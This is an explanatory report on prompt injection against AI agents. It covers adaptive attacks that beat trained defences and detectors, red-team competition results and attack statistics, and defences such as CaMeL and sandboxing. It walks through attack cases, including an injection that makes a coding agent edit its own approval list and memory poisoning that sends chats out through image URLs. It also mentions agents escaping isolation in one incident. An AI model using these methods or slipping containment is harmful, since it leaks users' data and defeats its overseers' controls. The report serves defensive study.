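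StruQ and MetaSecAlign train the model to follow instructions in the trusted part of the prompt and ignore those in the data. Most of the attacks that succeeded in tests by Nasr and colleagues imitated messages from a more trusted source. MetaSecAlign had reported a 2% success rate for a standard set of attacks, but the attacks in these tests succeeded against it 96% of the time. Nasr and colleagues compare this to earlier work on image recognition, where models trained on a fixed set of attacks learned to resist those attacks but not new ones.

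A detector is a separate, usually smaller model that reads incoming text and flags anything suspicious. Many of the attacks that got past the detectors read like ordinary office notes, such as one about a new record-keeping policy. A detector strict enough to stop them would also block many genuine notes. David C warns against filters that look for known phrases, because an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. Detectors can still stop crude attacks, and Google's study suggests that most malicious instructions on the public web are crude.

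Data Sentinel prompts a model to repeat a secret word while ignoring the suspicious text. If the model fails to repeat it, the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's, and raises an alarm if the agent makes the same tool call in both runs. Attackers evaded Data Sentinel by subtly redefining the model's task, and MELON by writing instructions that applied only in the first run.

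People were the strongest attackers. On a selected group of tasks and defences, the competitors together succeeded every time, while the automated search succeeded 69% of the time. Hundreds of people probably put in more effort than one search program, so the comparison is weak evidence of how well a typical person would do. But a developer whose product passes automated testing can't assume that it will withstand human attackers.

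These rates are for a well-equipped attacker. Nasr and colleagues gave their attacks plenty of computing power, and their search attack on the detectors could see how confident each detector was. A job applicant who hides an instruction in a CV has no such feedback. Security researchers assume strong attackers because a defence shouldn't depend on the attacker's ignorance, so the results are closer to a worst case than a forecast. The results also predate the models of 2026.

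### Training against an attacker that learns

According to Nasr and colleagues, training made image recognition models meaningfully robust only when researchers kept generating new attacks against the model as it learned. OpenAI does something similar for the agent in its Atlas browser. The automated attacker that came up with the resignation email is a language model trained by reinforcement learning. It drafts an injection and sends it to a simulator, which runs the browser agent on it and returns a record of the agent's reasoning and actions. The attacker uses this record to revise the draft, and repeats the process several times before choosing a final version. OpenAI then trains the agent on the attacks that currently work on it.

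This attacker can lead the agent through harmful tasks that take tens or hundreds of steps, and it has found strategies that OpenAI's human testers missed. It can also read the agent's private reasoning, which outsiders can't see. But training against it only teaches the agent to resist the kinds of attack it can generate, and people may well think of others.

OpenAI now uses an attacker called GPT-Red, which it trained through self-play, with attacking and defending models competing. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August 2026, GPT-Red's indirect attacks, which arrive in an email or on a web page, succeeded in 3.77% of attempts against GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's strongest model. Its direct attacks, in which a user tries to override the developer's instructions, succeeded in only about 0.05% of attempts. Ranking instructions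 by source evidently works much better against direct attacks than against indirect ones.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the next model and its safety tests, gives a success rate of 0.21% for indirect attempts. This is an 18-fold reduction from the previous model. However, OpenAI used the GPT-Red approach both to train Astra and to test it, so part of the improvement may be specific to attacks like GPT-Red's. A test by an outside attacker with different methods would be more convincing.

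### What public competitions found

Gray Swan, a company that tests AI systems for weaknesses, has run large public competitions in which outsiders attack agents for prizes. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment*, by Gray Swan and the UK AI Security Institute, describes the one held in March and April 2025. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 simulated workplaces, and more than 62,000 attempts succeeded. Participants got every model to engage in every type of forbidden behaviour.

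*Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1% of user sessions and direct ones in 5.7%. The gap was widest for forbidden actions, where the rates were 36.8% and 4.2%. The paper also describes a benchmark built from the best attacks. When the organisers replayed those attacks, most agents broke their rules on nearly every behaviour within 10 to 100 attempts. More capable models were not reliably harder to attack.

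*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later competition that covered only indirect attacks. In it, 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. For an attempt to succeed, the agent usually had to take the harmful action and also hide it from the user in its final answer. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

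These rates look much lower than those of 2025, but the two competitions aren't comparable. The tasks differed, the later one usually required concealment, and the earlier one counted sessions instead of single attempts. Attackers in the later competition also had the advantage of reading the agent's conversation so far and knowing exactly which action to trigger, but they could send only one message and couldn't respond to what the agent did next.

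Throughout the later competition, the number of successful attacks on every model rose roughly in line with the number of attempts, so the attackers weren't running out of ideas. Some attacks also worked well beyond their original target. Dziemian and colleagues found 63 nearly identical successful attacks in which the attacker told the agent it was inside a simulation. Together, these worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

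Attacks that beat strong models were especially likely to work on other models. The researchers replayed 44 attacks that had beaten Opus 4.5 and found that they succeeded 44% to 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the replayed attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus 4.5. A robust model therefore stops most attackers, but an attack that does beat it will probably work on its competitors too.

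### The latest figures from developers

Anthropic publishes more detailed figures than OpenAI on how attack success grows with repeated attempts. *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (Schneier, 2026) quotes results from Anthropic's July 2026 system card. Against Claude Opus 5, attackers succeeded 0.2% of the time with one attempt and 2.0% with 15. Against the older Opus 4.8, they succeeded 0.5% and 5.5% of the time. The most resistant model from another company was Meta's Muse Spark, where attackers succeeded 16.5% of the time within 15 attempts, compared with 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

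Anthropic developed this benchmark with Gray Swan and the British and American government institutes for AI testing. According to TechFeed, it applies 1,130 attacks to 28 scenarios in coding, tool use and operating graphical interfaces. Anthropic adopted it because Claude models had become almost immune to the attacks in the previous benchmark, which Gray Swan had built from the 2025 competition. Those attacks had broken nearly every agent little more than a year earlier.

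That is real progress, but it also shows how quickly a fixed set of attacks goes out of date. The new benchmark is also a fixed set, so it has the weakness that Nasr and colleagues criticised. After the 2026 competition, the participating developers received the attacks that had worked on their models. If they trained on those attacks, their newer models may do better on similar ones than on new kinds of attack.

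The ranking of models also depends on the test. On OpenAI's indirect attacks, the less capable versions of GPT-5.6, Terra and Luna, did slightly better than Sol, with attacks succeeding on 3.32% and 2.94% of attempts. On Anthropic's benchmark, they did worse than Sol. If two models' attack success rates differ by a factor of ten, an owner can probably trust that the model with the lower rate is safer, but small differences mean little.

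How often attacks succeed also depends on the setting. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of Opus 4.6, from February 2026, none of 200 attempts succeeded against a coding agent, but a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time when the model operated a graphical interface. It also reports that an adaptive tool made by Gray Swan succeeded against Opus 4.8 in 7.03% of single attempts on coding tasks, and in 2.09% with additional safeguards. It's unclear from these percentages whether the newer model was worse at resisting attacks on coding tasks or faced a stronger attacker.

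The most striking result concerns browsers. Anthropic had professional testers attack Opus 4.8's browser agent in 129 web environments kept out of training, and VentureBeat reports a success rate of about 31% before safeguards. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports a rate of zero for Opus 5 across 129 scenarios. Some of this improvement could come from safeguards around the model. The result is also weaker evidence if the testers reused old attacks instead of devising new ones for Opus 5. Even taken at face value, zero successes in 129 independent scenarios is statistically consistent with attacks succeeding in up to about 2% of scenarios.

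### What a low rate means after many attempts

PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes a 1% success rate for an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. At that rate, an attacker has about a 10% chance of succeeding at least once in 10 independent attempts (1 − 0.99¹⁰).

We can use published results to check how well the formula fits. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* gives attack success rates against Opus 4.5 after 1, 10 and 100 attempts on a Gray Swan benchmark of very strong attacks. The last column below shows the formula's predictions from the single-attempt rate.

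| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts allowed | Measured success | Predicted if independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, very strong attacks | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical interface, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | Almost 100% |
| Opus 4.8, 28-scenario benchmark | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7.2% |
| Opus 5, 28-scenario benchmark | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3.0% |

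The formula overestimates the attacker's success every time, and the error is largest after many attempts. This is probably because some tasks are much easier to attack than others. Suppose half of an agent's tasks resist every attack, and attacks on the other half succeed 2% of the time. The average success rate is still 1%. But after 100 attempts on a randomly chosen task, the attacker's chance of success is 43%, not the 63% the formula gives, and it can never exceed 50% because attacks on the resistant half always fail.

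Other kinds of dependence help the attacker, who can learn from failures and reuse attacks that work. When Dziemian and colleagues repeated successful attacks on the same Claude and GPT models, at least half worked again. An attacker reusing one of those would have a far better chance than the 0.5% average success rate against Opus 4.5 suggests.

Dependence also changes the risk across many users. If companies ran agents with unrelated weaknesses, an attack that beat one would usually fail against the rest. Companies that use the same model and harness share its weaknesses, so a particular attack may work against all of them or none. One owner may therefore face less risk than the formula suggests, while the provider of a popular product has to worry about many customers being compromised at once.

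### Does it matter if the problem is never fully solved?

In December 2025, OpenAI said that prompt injection, like scams, would probably never be fully solved. Its goal is for users to trust the agent as they would a capable colleague who knows about security. Around the same time, the browser company Brave warned that all AI-powered browsers were vulnerable to attacks like indirect prompt injection, as Fortune (2025) reported.

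The comparison with people is imperfect because copies of a model are identical. A fraudster who fools one employee has to start again with the next, but an attacker can practise on their own copy of a product, without alerting anyone, until they find something that works on the others. Defenders have an advantage too, since OpenAI could send an improved model to every Atlas user at once, while a company can't retrain its whole workforce overnight.

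The results for Opus 5 don't contradict OpenAI's statement, though they are much better than anything available when it was made and might make it seem too pessimistic. OpenAI was talking about a complete solution, and a model can fall short of that and still be good enough for many uses. Most owners need to know whether an attack would cost the attacker more than it could gain them.

By that measure, the defenders have made progress. At a success rate of 3.77%, an attacker needs about 27 attempts on average for one success, assuming the attempts are independent. At 0.21%, the average is 476. The difference matters most when each attempt has a drawback for the attacker, such as needing a new email account or risking being noticed, and less when the attacker can practise in private with an automated attacker. OpenAI expects its own automated attacker to improve as language models do, and criminals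 will have better models too.

Attacks that are hard to find can also be easy to reuse. The 2026 competition offered $40,000 in prizes and produced roughly 60 successful attacks on its most robust model. That is a lot of effort to break into one person's calendar, but little per victim if the same attack works on thousands of customers of a popular product. Developers can block known attacks quickly, as OpenAI tries to do, but customers are exposed until the fix arrives.

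Choosing a more robust model is worthwhile for an individual owner, since the differences between models are large and switching may be easy. But the owner can't predict how their own agent will perform from a published average, such as the 0.5% for Opus 4.5 in the 2026 competition. Attackers never beat the model in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted, but beat it at least once in the other 13, and an owner can't tell from the average which group their agent belongs in. Having skilled people attack the agent could reveal a weakness, but if they fail, someone with a new idea might still succeed.

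## Limiting what a manipulated agent can do

An agent's owner can't be sure that nobody will manipulate the model, but can limit in advance what a manipulated model can do. This is the strongest argument that organisations can secure the agents they already run. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* compares the model to a program on a computer. An operating system can restrict a program whether or not the program is malicious, because it can't open a file or use the network without going through the operating system. An agent's owner can likewise enforce rules on the model in software that no prompt can change.

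### Principles from operating systems

*Least privilege* means that each component gets only the permissions its task needs, so the recruiting agent would lose access to old applications. *Complete mediation* means that every request goes through the reference monitor, including web requests that could carry a CV's contents in the address.

*Tamper resistance* protects the trusted computing base, including the policy. If the agent can edit the list of permitted email addresses, the monitor will allow any address an attacker gets the agent to add. According to the paper, people can also undermine these protections by approving requests they don't understand or by writing a policy that is too loose.

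These rules control access, but the recruiting agent needs both to read CVs and to send email for its job. *Information-flow control* deals with that combination by labelling data with its origin and sensitivity. Software copies the labels to anything derived from the data and checks them before sending the data anywhere.

### Two attacks and what went wrong

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* applies these principles to eleven attacks that researchers demonstrated on real products. One targeted Amp, Sourcegraph's coding agent. Amp asked for permission before running most commands, but it could edit the settings file that listed the exceptions. A prompt injection could therefore make the agent add a command to the list and run it without asking. The approval step worked as designed, but Amp lacked tamper resistance. Making the file read-only for the agent would have stopped this attack,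 even if the injection still fooled the model.

The SpAIware attack on ChatGPT's Mac app exploited its memory feature, which stores facts about the user for later conversations. A malicious web page or document could get the app to save instructions there, and from then on the app sent the user's conversations to the attacker's server, hidden in the address of an invisible image. The attack worked because the app let outsiders write to a memory it trusted, could contact any server even when the user's request didn't call for it, and did nothing to stop private text from leaving. Blocking unknown servers would have prevented the theft, but the false memory would have remained.

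All eleven attacks broke the rules of secure information flow, and in at least six the agent had more permissions than it needed. This is less impressive than it sounds, because the attacks aren't a representative sample and it is easier to name the missing principle after an attack than to apply it beforehand. Johann Rehberger published ten of the eleven, and his website is one of the paper's listed affiliations. For some of the attacks, the obvious remedy would be incomplete even by the paper's own account. Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, leaked data through links, and nobody can list every safe address on the internet.

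### CaMeL, step by step

Information-flow control is hard to apply to an ordinary agent because the model mixes everything it reads in one prompt. In 2025, Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published CaMeL, a way around this problem. CaMeL divides the work between two language models and an interpreter, ordinary software that runs a program line by line (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, *CaMeLoT*, 2026). The division comes from an earlier proposal by Willison.

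Suppose a user asks the agent to send Bob the document he requested in the last meeting, and adds that Bob's email address is in the meeting notes. Other people can edit the notes, so the agent can't trust what's in them.

1. A *privileged* model reads the user's request and the descriptions of the available tools. It writes a short program and never sees the notes.
2. The interpreter starts the program and fetches the notes. It stores them as a variable, which the program can pass around but the privileged model can't read.
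3. A *quarantined* model, which has no tools, reads the notes. It returns the name of the document and Bob's address in a fixed format.
4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a security policy, a small function that looks at the call and the labels and returns "allow" or "deny".

A simplified version of the program might look like this:

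```
notes = read_file("last meeting")
answer = ask_quarantined("Which document did Bob request? What is his address?", notes)
document = find_file(answer.document)
send_email(answer.address, document)
```

If someone has added a line to the notes telling the agent to delete the user's files, the quarantined model may be fooled, but it can only return a document name and an address. The program has no step that deletes anything, so no files are deleted.

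A subtler attacker could replace Bob's address in the notes with their own. The program would then run as planned and send the document to the attacker, unless a policy prevented it. Such a policy might allow the agent to send a document only to people who already have permission to open it. The interpreter would then compare the attacker's address with the document's label and block the email.

The attacker could also change the name of the document. If Bob has permission to read the other document, the policy allows the email and he gets the wrong one. CaMeL cannot determine which document Bob wanted.

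### What CaMeL guarantees

*Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) separates CaMeL's protection into two parts. The first is *control-flow integrity*, which means the agent can take only the actions in a plan made from trusted information. Untrusted data can determine which branch of the plan the program follows, but can't add a branch. The second is that the interpreter enforces the security policies on every tool call. Both protections hold however badly the quarantined model behaves, as long as the interpreter works correctly.

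Neither part ensures that the values in the plan are true. An attacker who controls the notes can also control a summary of them, and the user may act on that summary. CaMeL also treats whatever the user types as trusted, so a user who pastes in text from a malicious website can let the attacker influence the plan. The guarantee also depends on the quality of the policies, and without any, the attack that replaced the address would have succeeded.

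Information can also leak through the agent's decisions. If a plan emails the company's lawyer only when the notes mention a takeover, anyone who notices that the agent sent the email learns about the takeover, even if the email itself contains nothing confidential. According to *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), the confidentiality guarantee of FIDES, a similar design, does not cover leaks of this kind. The CaMeL researchers demonstrated comparable leaks in their own system.

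The standard test for such designs is AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 user tasks and 35 attacker goals in simulated office, Slack, banking and travel settings. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) cites published results in which CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks while under attack, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and no attack of the kind it is meant to stop succeeded. CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many tokens, which makes each task more expensive.

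One drawback of CaMeL is that its privileged model can't read a tool's output before deciding what to do with it, as an ordinary agent can. It has to write code for output it will never see, so developers have to describe the format of every tool's output in advance. This takes some work, but they only have to do it once for each tool.

### Simpler designs

An agent with a narrow task may not need defenses this complex. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes six designs that share one rule: once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must not be able to trigger any harmful action.

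| Pattern | How it works | What an attacker can still do |
|---|---|---|
| Action selector | The model picks from a fixed list of actions and never sees the results | Get the model to pick the wrong item, if the attacker writes the request |
| Plan, then execute | The model fixes its list of tool calls before reading anything untrusted | Change the content of a planned email |
| Map-reduce | A separate model reads each document and returns a restricted answer, such as yes or no | Get their own document misclassified |
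| Dual LLM | One model plans and acts, and another reads untrusted text without tools | Change the values that the reading model returns |
| Code, then execute | The planning model writes a full program, as in CaMeL | Change the data that passes through the program |
| Context minimisation | The software deletes the user's prompt before the model writes its reply | Influence the action the model chose before the deletion |

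Map-reduce suits the recruiting agent well. A separate model could read each CV and return only a number, and ordinary software could rank the candidates and send the fixed invitations. A hidden line in a CV could still raise that candidate's score but couldn't lower anyone else's. The agent could no longer write personal messages, which is probably a small loss for the company.

All six patterns gain their security by restricting the agent to certain tasks, so they are less suited to someone who wants one assistant for everything. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues think general-purpose agents are unlikely to provide reliable security guarantees as long as they rely on the current kind of language model.

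### Several agents, and agents that use screens

CaMeL was designed for a single agent, but companies increasingly have one agent hand work to others. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested whether CaMeL still protects such a system. They built one in which a coordinating agent could call on one agent to search a database and another to send messages, with all three using CaMeL. The user asked the system to summarize all job applicants and send the summary to a colleague, Julie, on Slack. The researchers had hidden an instruction in the database to email the information to an outside address.

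The database agent and the coordinating agent followed their original plans. But the coordinating agent included the summary in its instructions to the messaging agent, which treated everything from the coordinating agent as a trusted request. The messaging agent's privileged model therefore read the hidden instruction and added the outside email to its plan. The applicants' data leaked even though each agent had followed CaMeL's rules.

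The fix gives agents separate channels for instructions and data. The interpreter rejects any call whose instruction text depends on a tool's output. Peters-Gill and colleagues compared this version with the original on a multi-agent adaptation of AgentDojo. The percentages below are shares of 949 attacked tasks for each model and setting.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL in each agent | CaMeL with separate channels |
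|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Most of the benefit goes to older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, so this benchmark can't show whether CaMeL makes it safer. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks might well succeed against the model. They ran all their tests without security policies, so the results cover the fixed plan but not the label checks. One of the researchers, Ilia Shumailov, helped design CaMeL and now works at the AI Sequrity Company.

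On a separate benchmark of professional tasks for teams of agents, putting CaMeL in each agent lowered the success rate by an average of 21.6 percentage points, compared with the original seven. The two strongest models lost 13.4 points. Separating the channels lowered the success rate by another 3.2 points on average, but by less than one point for the strongest models. More capable models seem to be better at planning without seeing untrusted data, so the loss may continue to shrink.

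Agents that operate a screen are a harder case, because they normally look at the screen before each click. In *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write a plan covering everything it expected might appear. These plans averaged 213 lines, compared with 52 on AgentDojo, and about half their steps were fallbacks that the agent didn't use on any given run. The agent retained up to 57% of the performance of leading models on OSWorld, a benchmark of everyday computer tasks.

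Label checks work less well for agents that click on a screen. A policy can decide whether an email may go to a certain address, but "click at this point" could have almost any effect. Foerster and colleagues placed a fake cookie notice inside an advertisement. The agent's plan already included a step for closing cookie notices, so the agent clicked on the advertisement and went to the attacker's site without departing from its plan. The researchers tried to catch such tricks by checking the page's code or consulting a second model, but an attacker could exploit weaknesses in both checks.

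If a plan exists before the agent acts, software can also check it in advance. Nikolaou and colleagues translate CaMeL's programs into a form that works with a model checker, a tool that examines every possible path through a system for violations. If a company forbids disconnecting a computer from the network without approval, the checker can, before any tool runs, reject a plan that lacks the approval step. It then reports the path that breaks the rule, which the privileged model can use to repair the plan. Because the method simplifies loops, it may reject some safe plans.

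### Have these designs faced a serious attacker?

Narisetty and colleagues at the company LaunchSafe point out that researchers have mostly tested these systems on fixed sets of attacks. The twelve defences in the previous section also looked strong in such tests, until Nasr and colleagues designed attacks to beat them.

The comparison is fair, but rewording an instruction, which may get it past a detector, cannot change a rule that the agent may email only certain addresses. The attacker instead has to find a harmful action that the rules allow, a value with the wrong label, or a flaw in the interpreter. A fixed list of injected instructions hardly tests for any of these.

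Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent, which checks each tool call against rules that a language model writes for the task. Progent reduced the success rate of attacks on AgentDojo from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack written with Progent in mind did no better, succeeding 2.6% of the time. The test used one small model and one hand-written attack template, so it is only weak evidence that rules outside the model are harder to beat. A larger test with skilled human attackers would be much more informative.

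Mainstream products have adopted parts of this approach. Codex runs its own commands in a sandbox, and Claude Code combines permission rules with an optional sandbox and a model that assesses proposed actions. Narisetty and colleagues also mention a deployed form of FIDES that treats unlabeled data as trusted. But no mainstream product appears to keep its planning model away from untrusted text as CaMeL does, so the strongest guarantees come from research systems that few people use.

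### Four agents in practice

The agents people run often lack much older protections. OpenClaw is an open-source agent that users install on their own computers and connect to their files, email, calendars and chat accounts. They can add skills, which are instructions that third parties publish, sometimes with programs attached. Within five months of OpenClaw's release in November 2025, a public list included more than 100 of its vulnerabilities, five of them critical.

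*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) tested OpenClaw and three similar agents against 16 attacks, 11 through chat messages and five through malicious skills. Before each attack, the researchers restored the agent's virtual machine to the same clean state. A monitor in the operating system recorded which files and network connections the agent used, so they didn't have to rely on the agent's own account. An attack counted as successful if it worked at least once in three attempts.

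| Agent | Main design idea | Attacks that succeeded | Attacks that failed | Not applicable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenClaw | Many features | 16 | 0 | 0 |
| NemoClaw | OpenClaw inside a restricted container | 11 | 5 | 0 |
| IronClaw | Security as a priority | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Nanobot | A small amount of code | 7 | 8 | 1 |

Pirch and colleagues attribute IronClaw's good result to its focus on security and its shorter list of features. Just as few attacks succeeded against Nanobot, although more attacks were applicable to it. Nanobot's sandboxing is off by default, but the researchers turned it on because its documentation recommends this. A user who skipped that step would probably have a much less secure agent.

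Sandboxing made the clearest difference. Five attacks tried to reach protected parts of the agent or the computer, such as the agent's code or stored passwords. All five succeeded against OpenClaw, which has no sandbox by default, and none succeeded against Nanobot. One attack changed IronClaw's configuration, and one got NemoClaw to reveal its system prompt (the developer's standing instructions to the model).

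Two attacks worked on all four agents. In one, a person chatting with the agent obtained a secret that another user had told it. In the other, the agent sent a message to a stranger on the attacker's behalf. A sandbox around the whole agent doesn't prevent either attack, because the agent is allowed to read both users' conversations and send messages. Preventing them would require separate storage for each user and a rule about whom the agent may contact.

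The researchers ran the main tests with Qwen3.5, an open-weight model, and then repeated them on OpenClaw and IronClaw with other models. They conclude that the choice of model has little effect on a substantial part of the attacks. That is true of IronClaw, where six attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.5. But on OpenClaw, which offered little protection, only five of the 16 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.5, so the stronger model helped considerably. The researchers didn't rewrite the failed OpenClaw attacks for GPT-5.5, and some would probably work after a few changes.

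Most of the proposed defences are familiar from operating systems:

- give each tool call only the data it needs, instead of the whole shared prompt;
- require skills to declare their permissions, and have the agent's software enforce them;
- apply one set of network rules to web requests, email, chat and command-line programs;
- prevent skills from replacing trusted tools;
- let the agent's software add to the logs, but let nobody rewrite them.

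Several of these protections already existed in some form in at least one of the four agents. Pirch and colleagues argue that combining them would improve security without any new research. The tests used the developers' recommended settings from spring 2026, and the researchers reported the flaws to the developers, so newer versions may do better. Sixteen direct attacks can expose an agent's flaws but can't show that it is safe.

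### Where the rules come from

Somebody has to write the rules that a monitor enforces. The developer of a phone app can list the permissions it needs because the app always does the same things. But an agent's task may be a sentence the user has just typed, such as "sort out my travel for the conference", which doesn't make clear whether the agent may spend £900 or send the user's passport number to a hotel. A rule against sharing sensitive data doesn't solve this either, because the monitor can check an address or a file name but has no definition of "sensitive".

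A language model could turn each request into precise rules, as in Progent. But if the model misinterprets the request, the monitor will enforce the wrong rules. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* objects that this puts an unpredictable component inside the trusted computing base. It proposes software that would translate requests into formal policies and verify that the two match, but describes this as an open problem because any automatic check also has to interpret ambiguous language.

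The problem is much smaller for an agent that always does the same job. A person can decide once that the recruiting agent may send only the standard invitation, and only to people who have applied, no matter how anyone words a request.

Labels cause a different problem, which researchers call label explosion. When a language model combines several sources, nobody can reliably tell which of them influenced each part of the answer, so the software has to give the answer every source's labels. Suppose an agent summarises 200 emails, one containing salaries and another from a stranger. The summary is labelled both confidential and untrusted, even if it mentions neither email. Anything the agent derives from the summary inherits these labels, and after a few steps the agent may have almost nothing it is allowed to send or act on.

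Developers can reduce how many labels mix by having a separate model read each email. They can also allow exceptions, such as releasing the total of a salary list but not the individual figures. Every exception weakens the rule, though, and someone has to decide when to grant one. If the agent asks a person each time, its security depends on that person's attention. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* also suggests measuring how much each source actually affected the answer. This might keep labels useful, but a measurement with errors can't provide the same guarantee as a strict rule.

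Some useful tasks require an agent to follow instructions from untrusted text, which designs like CaMeL are meant to prevent. For example, a coding agent following a project's installation guide has to take its next steps from a file that strangers can edit. CaMeL's privileged model can't plan those steps in advance because it isn't allowed to read the file. Foerster and colleagues describe this as a fundamental limitation of such designs. Average performance losses on benchmarks may therefore understate the loss for someone who mainly needs this kind of work.

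For such tasks, the owner can still restrict where the agent works. The coding agent could follow the guide inside a sandbox that contains no secret keys and can reach only a few approved servers. A malicious guide might then lead the agent to ruin the project's files in the sandbox, but the agent couldn't steal anything from the rest of the computer. This protects less than a fixed plan would, because the attacker still chooses the agent's actions, but it is often good enough if the owner can discard the sandbox's contents.

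### Will capable models break out?

All of this assumes that the sandbox and the monitor are secure. A capable enough model might find a flaw in them, however good the policy is. In the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident, the agents escaped their isolation without an outside attacker directing them.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* replies that OpenAI applied the principles incompletely. OpenAI restricted the agents' direct connections but left an indirect route open through a shared service, which violated complete mediation. The agents also had broader network access than they needed, and separate runs that should have been isolated could communicate. On this view, the incident shows that containment needs to be better, not that it is bound to fail.

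The reply rebuts the claim that containment can't work, because an escape through a gap left open is little evidence about the strength of the other controls. But it doesn't show that anyone can reliably close every gap. Almost any escape will look afterwards like a violation of some principle, so if every failure counts as incomplete application, no incident could ever count against the approach. To test the approach, developers would have to specify the containment in advance, have outsiders inspect it, and then see whether capable agents can get out.

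OpenAI had plenty of expertise and a strong reason to contain its agents, yet it missed the route they used. Better models will probably find smaller gaps. They may also help defenders find those gaps first, but an agent needs only one that the defenders haven't closed. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* acknowledges that containment is difficult when it depends on large, general-purpose services.

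It also identifies an advantage of rules over training. If the owner removes a permission and the monitor works correctly, everything the old rules prohibited stays prohibited. Retraining doesn't guarantee this, because it may make a model better at resisting one attack and worse at resisting another.

The objection matters more for agents with more access. If the recruiting agent can only return a score between 1 and 10, its owner can check every possible output, and a more capable model gains very little. An agent that runs its own programs, installs software and uses shared services has far more ways to attack its surroundings. Developers of such agents have good principles to follow, but no one has publicly demonstrated that their containment would hold against the most capable models.

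## Retrofitting systems that are already running

These principles are easiest to apply to an agent that nobody has built yet, but the recruiting agent is already running. It can access six years of applications and has a script that someone in HR wrote. Its owner can still change some layers more than others, because different people control the model, the software around it, the accounts the agent uses and the information it has saved.

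### What can still change after release

| Layer | Who can change it | How fast | What stays exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted model | The provider | Usually days or weeks, for all users at once | Attacks the provider hasn't found |
| Harness | Its vendor, then anyone who runs a copy | At once if the vendor hosts it, otherwise whenever each user updates | Modified copies and copies nobody updates |
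| Add-ons and tool servers | Each maintainer | About five weeks on average, for flaws that get a fix | Abandoned projects and incomplete fixes |
| Permissions and credentials | The agent's owner | Minutes to change, often much longer to work out what to change | Data and keys an attacker has already copied |
| Stored memory | The owner or the service provider | Minutes, once someone finds the bad entry | Planted entries that nobody recognises |
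| Self-hosted agents | Whoever runs each installation | Days, or never | Old versions, and access the agent has by design |
| Open-weight models | Nobody, for copies people have downloaded | Never, though an owner can switch models | Every weakness of the old copy |

The provider of a hosted model can repair it for everyone at once, as OpenAI did with the Atlas agent. Customers don't have to do anything, but they also have little control over the change. A new version may handle some of their work differently, so careful customers test it first or stay on the old version for as long as the provider offers it. Until they switch, they keep the old version's weaknesses. A vendor that hosts the harness can update it just as quickly. If users install the harness themselves, the vendor can only publish a fix and rely on them to notice it.

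Tool servers depend on many separate maintainers. *Mitigating Taint-Style Vulnerabilities in MCP Servers via Security-Aware Tool Descriptions* (Shi, Fu and colleagues, 2026) collected 53 flaws in 45 servers that use the Model Context Protocol. In 43 cases, the server passed outside input to a sensitive operation, such as a system command, without checking it properly. Fixes took 37.3 days on average, and unfixed flaws had been public for 92.3 days on average. Of the 41 fixes the researchers examined, four left the flaw exploitable. The average fix changed about 200 lines of code.

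An owner who can't wait for the maintainer may be able to work around a flaw. Shi and colleagues rewrote the tools' descriptions to warn the model about dangerous inputs, and had the model reconsider each call before making it. On GPT-4o, this cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 56.6% to 0.04%. The rewritten descriptions alone cut it to 6.7%, and descriptions that warned of the wrong flaw did nearly as well, at 9.9%, so much of the benefit may come from making the model generally more cautious. These rates come from a fixed set of prompts, and adaptive attacks could succeed much more often.

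An attack can persist in stored memory after the vendor fixes the flaw that let it in. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) describes how OpenClaw adds instruction files, skills and earlier conversation to the prompt before each call to the model. A malicious line in any of them can influence the agent repeatedly. The owner can delete everything, but this also removes useful memories. Deleting only the suspicious ones requires a record of where each came from, which the software must have kept from the start.

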